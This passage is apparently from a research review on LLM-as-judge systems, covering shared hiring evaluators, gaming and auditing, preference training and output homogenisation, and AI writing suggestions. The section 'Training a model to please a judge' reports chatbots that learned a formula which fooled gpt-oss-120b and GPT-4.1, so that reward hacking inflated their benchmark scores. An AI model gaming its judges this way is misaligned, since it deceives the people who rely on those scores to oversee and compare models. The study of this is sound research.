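These comparisons give polyculture more information because it uses many evaluators instead of one. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a monoculture could use the same information by combining all the evaluators into one system, called an ensemble. If the ensemble gave each applicant the highest score from any evaluator, it could select as well as Peng and Garg's polyculture does. Averaging the scores would often work better, because it uses all of them.

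In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan compared an averaging ensemble with separate evaluators and an ordinary shared one. The ensemble always chose the best people. Separate evaluators did nearly as well, and the ordinary shared evaluator was somewhat worse. In the repeated hiring simulations, the ensemble made much better hires than separate evaluators did and left about as few candidates misjudged.

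The size of this advantage depends on the errors being independent. In the simulations, each score had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 25 independent scores reduces that to 0.1. If the errors had a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel of nine LLM judges, averaging would reduce it only to about 0.32. Correlated errors would weaken polyculture for the same reason, so they don't favour one system over the other.

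Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical. One firm may give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central developer may not find it worthwhile to collect both. An ensemble of hiring managers would have to ask each manager about each applicant, which defeats the purpose of automation. By contrast, sending a résumé to five LLM judges is cheap, but all five read the same résumé, so the ensemble lacks whatever a manager would have learned from an interview.

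Competition might fill such gaps. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if a shared evaluator overlooks good people, a firm can profit by finding new information and hiring them. That works only if the firm suspects that the evaluator is wrong. Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants later perform, so a mistake could last a long time before anyone profits from correcting it.

### Gaming and auditing

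A shared evaluator gives applicants a single target. Suppose an applicant can, with the same effort, either learn a trick that adds ten points to one evaluator's score or acquire a skill that adds three points to every evaluator's. If all firms use the same evaluator, the trick adds ten points everywhere. If ten firms use different evaluators, the trick helps at only one of them, though an applicant who badly wants that job may still prefer it. If all ten firms instead share an ensemble that averages the ten evaluators, the trick adds one point and the skill adds three. Hedden and Raghavan therefore conclude that monoculture in general doesn't encourage gaming more than polyculture does, although a simple form of it might.

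The example overstates the benefit of using different evaluators when those evaluators are LLM judges. If the judges all prefer LLM-written text, having a chatbot rewrite an application may raise its score from each judge and from an ensemble of them.

A shared system has the advantage of being easier to audit. An auditor can send it pairs of applications that differ in one respect, and the result is relevant to every employer that uses it. If employers use different LLMs, an auditor who finds bias in one may learn little about the others. *Monocultural Biases* cites one study in which LLMs discriminated against women in hiring and another that found the reverse. The advantage is smaller if employers write their own prompts, because an audit of the model alone would miss any bias that a prompt introduces.

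Public access to a screening model makes it easier both to audit and to game. If employers use a publicly available model, applicants can try out different versions of a résumé on it before they apply. They may not know the employer's prompt, but they don't need it to exploit a preference that the model shows under most prompts. A vendor that controls access to its model can let auditors run thousands of tests without letting applicants do the same.

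### What applies to LLM judges

The closest test with LLMs is Kim and colleagues' simulated hiring market, whose results mostly fit the theory. But the researchers picked the shared model at random from 20 instead of using the most accurate one. The simulation therefore doesn't test Kleinberg and Raghavan's question of whether firms would be better off with their own, less accurate recruiters than with the best available algorithm.

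The theory also assumes that firms would judge independently if they didn't share an evaluator. But LLMs from different companies don't judge independently of one another, and neither do people. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. The theory therefore probably overstates what firms lose by sharing an evaluator. Two employers that give one LLM different rubrics may also get somewhat different rankings, so they lose less independence than firms that buy an identical list.

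Whether many LLM judges would make good selections together depends on how often they make extreme errors, which neither an average error rate nor a correlation between judges measures. A scale from 1 to 10 limits the size of errors, but it can also produce ties. Peng and Garg's proof assumes that scores can take any value within a range, while LLM judges often give whole numbers and use only a few of them. If most good applicants get a 9 from at least one judge, their highest scores can't distinguish the best applicants from the other good ones.

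The exploration argument applies only to evaluators that learn from results. An LLM with fixed weights doesn't change when someone it rejected succeeds elsewhere, unless a developer retrains it or adds the outcome to its prompt. It may keep undervaluing an unfamiliar type of candidate because it gets no feedback at all. Adding more LLM judges would help only if some of them valued that type of candidate differently from the start.

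The two-firm paradox doesn't arise in grading, because one teacher's verdict doesn't limit another's choices. If a shared LLM is more accurate than each teacher, replacing the teachers with it raises the average accuracy of the verdicts, though students lose a second opinion.

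## How judges' preferences shape what models and people write

Developers train models on judges' verdicts, so a judge's preferences can shape what those models write, and similar judges may then approve of the result. The theory of shared evaluators leaves this effect out because it treats the texts as fixed. One experiment has shown an extreme form of the effect. The same process may explain why chatbots from different companies give similar answers, but that is only an inference, and a reanalysis in September 2026 found that the best-known evidence overstates the similarity. People who write with AI suggestions also come to write more alike, but that can happen without any judge.

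### From a preference to a habit

Developers can have a judge score many answers, then train a model to imitate the highest-scoring ones. Or they can use the scores as rewards, so that training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

With rewards, a slight preference can become a fixed habit. Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. If training fully succeeds, the probabilities q of two answers a and b satisfy

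q(a)/q(b) = q₀(a)/q₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

where q₀ stands for the original probabilities and r for the reward. If the rewards come from a reward model whose raters preferred a with probability p, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the last factor equal to p/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/β.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β and proves that training with β in this range greatly over-represents the majority's preference. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. With β = 0.01, a 51% majority has about the same effect. Real training usually stops well before this point.

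The formula is the same whether the raters are people or LLM judges, and people also favour typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to prefer answers to which a language model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. According to the familiarity explanation of self-preference, LLM judges favour predictable text too. If that is right, using an LLM judge would not correct this tendency.

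Judges are not the only cause of uniform output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model through the same three stages of training. One lost most of its variety while imitating example answers, before any training on preferences, which the study attributes to examples written by only one or two related models. The other kept some variety through that stage, but preference training then removed much of it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a similar case, in which researchers traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. A judge may or may not have helped choose such examples. Training also does not always make output more uniform, since some models vary more than the texts they are supposed to match.

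### Training a model to please a judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when chatbots are trained on rewards from a judge. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, some directly and some after reasoning. These small judges supplied the rewards for training three chatbots, including Llama-3.1-8B. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the chatbots' answers to new requests.

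When the small judge scored answers without reasoning first, the chatbots' rewards kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell because they had learned to exploit the small judge's faults. Chatbots trained with a reasoning judge got very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these chatbots had learned a formula that fooled gpt-oss-120b as well.

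The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, the small Llama model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. The researchers had seen such tricks in early trials and had added a rule against them to the judge's prompt.

This experiment covers most of the loop, from a judge's scores to a changed model to another judge's approval. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that other companies' judges lack. The experiment also shows a model learning to deceive judges, which is more drastic than picking up their taste in prose. Preference leakage, in which a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own answers, is a milder example. Because gpt-oss-120b is an LLM, its scores can't show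 whether human readers would have liked the intermediate stages better or worse.

Both kinds of small judge had agreed well with gpt-oss-120b beforehand on a fixed set of answers, with only a small difference between them. A test on existing answers is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will perform once a model starts adapting to it.

### When a system contains its own judge

A system can also adapt to a judge without any training. Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, discusses systems that search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. Many now use an LLM judge internally to choose the most relevant documents, and human assessors have confirmed that this improves several of them. Dietz argues that using a judge this way also makes an LLM judge unsuitable for evaluating these systems, because the score partly measures their access to the judge's opinion.

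Choosing drafts by a judge's score can improve their quality and still lead the judge to overrate them. Suppose the score is the sum of an answer's quality and the judge's taste, which vary independently along bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A system writes ten drafts and submits the one its judge scores highest. On average, that draft scores 2.18 points above a typical draft, but only 1.09 of those points come from quality. A rival system uses no judge, and its answers are 1.5 points better in quality than a typical draft. The judge scores the first system higher, 2.18 to 1.5, although the rival's answers are better. A second judge would rank the systems correctly if its taste were unrelated to the first judge's, but would make the same mistake if it shared that taste.

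Developers usually validate a judge by checking that it ranks existing systems as people do. Dietz objects that most of those systems had no judge inside them, so the result may not hold for newer systems that do. Using a panel of judges or varying the prompt doesn't solve the problem for long, because developers can build the same panel into their systems. Dietz therefore recommends collecting new human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation. These can contradict a reward model even if it has learned to imitate older human ratings.

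Dietz presents an argument without new data. Studies that Dietz cites have measured the circularity in particular systems, but the claim that the whole field is drifting towards what judges reward is a forecast.

### How similar models' answers are

If many developers train against similar judges, their models should become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' answers are. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them, 50 times per request. A program converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity score between two embeddings is 1 for identical texts and was between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

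When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max at the top of that range. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from other models.

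Jiang and colleagues also tested whether judges recognise that several answers can be equally good. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers. Four LLM judges and six reward models then scored the same answers. Their scores tracked the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. The researchers conclude that training may overvalue one answer among several that people like equally. Under the formula for rewards, a reward gap of 0.4 with β = 0.1 would make one answer about 55 times as likely as another.

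Some of that drop is unavoidable, though. If answers have nearly the same human rating, even an excellent judge has little variation to track. Many contested answers also have similar average ratings, because ratings split between 1 and 5 average out near the middle. Measuring how much of the drop comes from the judges would require comparing them with individual human raters on the same answers.

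### A reappraisal of the evidence

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' original study and collected 9,000 new answers from 15 models. They began with the original study's lead example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported, based on a two-dimensional plot of the answers' embeddings, that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Similar plots of the new answers captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

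Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones, and weaving in only 3.3% and 13.6%. The rest were spread over many rarer ideas. Most answers did therefore use the same cliché, but the description of two clusters was wrong. Time was also an unrepresentative topic, because each model's answers were most repetitive on it out of the twelve topics tested.

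Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline, which uses answers to unrelated requests. Those answers differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. They instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
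|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20–32% |
| Same request, same model, any ideas | 61% |

High similarity is therefore still two to three times as common as it would be if the answers all had different ideas. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker, because pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the low end of the range for answers from two different models. However, the new baseline may hide some real uniformity because it also consists of models' answers. If all models share a style, that style makes even answers with different ideas more similar.

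Neither study compares the models with people. The river metaphor goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might use it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most submissions came from LLMs.

They also tried five more demanding prompts, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers Claude could classify, but the number of different ideas did not increase significantly. The share of answers Claude could not classify also rose sharply, and nobody tested the quality of the answers. Prompting therefore changes what models write, but it may change the wording more than the ideas.

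### Where uniform answers are wanted

Whether similarity is a fault depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests into eight types according to what should vary between answers. Five of them are:

| Type | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
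| Several right answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The country |
| Maths problem | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice | A Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

The number 196 has nine divisors, so a model that sometimes gives eight as the answer is making an error. A second method of finding the answer can still help a student who didn't follow the first. A story has no correct plot for the answers to converge on, and someone who asks for another story wants a different one.

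Asking a model for varied answers can produce errors when a question has only one right answer. Jain and colleagues sampled five answers to each factual question and found that, when told only to be diverse, models gave two different answers on average, at least one of which must have been wrong. When the prompt specified what should vary for each type of request, the three commercial models consistently gave one answer to factual questions and more varied answers to creative ones.

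A judge should always reward the same answer to an arithmetic problem, but stories should vary. A judge that scores one story at a time can't reward variety, however well it judges quality, because that requires comparing several answers. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias may deserve a 9, and it will get a 9 no matter how many similar stories the model has written.

LLM judges may be able to tell whether two answers differ in a meaningful way. Jain and colleagues put that question to 11 people, using 105 pairs of answers. LLM judges that were told what should vary agreed closely with the majority (correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a measure based on embeddings). But for creative writing, two of the three judges did worse than the embeddings. That result is very rough, because there were only about 15 pairs of each type.

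### Writing with AI suggestions

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether a writing assistant makes people write alike. Sixty people in India and 58 in the United States wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

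Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average embedding similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for aided ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the change went beyond the choice of food or festival. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

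The suggestions also changed what people wrote about. Indians who wrote unaided about Diwali, the festival of lights, often described religious rituals such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. With suggestions, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The evidence that the writing moved specifically towards American style is weaker. Aided Indian texts moved closer to unaided American ones (effect size 0.22), but aided American texts also moved closer to unaided Indian ones (0.12). Indian participants accepted more of the suggestions, which made up 53% of their text compared with 42% for Americans, and this could explain some of the difference in effect size. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each text appears in many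 pairs, so the published p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

Nobody scored these texts, so the experiment shows how suggestions affect writing but can't be used to predict the effect of a judge. Suggestions and judges may even shift writing in different directions, since the image judges in VOIR DIRE agreed more with Chinese raters than with American ones.

### Writing for an LLM judge

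A judge could change how people write even if they never use a chatbot. A student who practises with an automated grader may notice that informal sentences lower the score and stop writing them. Applicants may share tips about what gets through screening, and teachers may build them into their lessons. Writers have good reason to adapt, particularly if the judge marks down their usual style. If most graders and employers use similar judges, the same style will score well with most of them, and many people may adopt it.

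None of the experiments described so far observed people doing this. The résumé studies show that having a model rewrite a summary can help an applicant, but the researchers did the rewriting. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, review evidence that people's writing becomes more uniform when they use LLMs, but this is again an effect of LLMs helping people write.

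An LLM judge's effect on how people write would be hard to detect in ordinary records. If the essays that win places at a university became more alike after it introduced an LLM judge, applicants might have adapted to the judge or let a chatbot write for them, or the university might have admitted more people who already wrote in the style the judge scored highly. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people write several essays without AI help and randomly assigning each person to receive scores from an LLM or from human graders. If essays in the LLM-scored group became more alike than those in the human-scored group, the judge would be the likely cause.

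Sourati and colleagues describe a longer loop, in which people absorb the habits of LLMs and what those people write then becomes training data for later models. They acknowledge that a common standard can reduce bias against non-standard dialects and make communication easier. They also point out that researchers lack long-term studies of how relying on LLMs changes the way people think and write.
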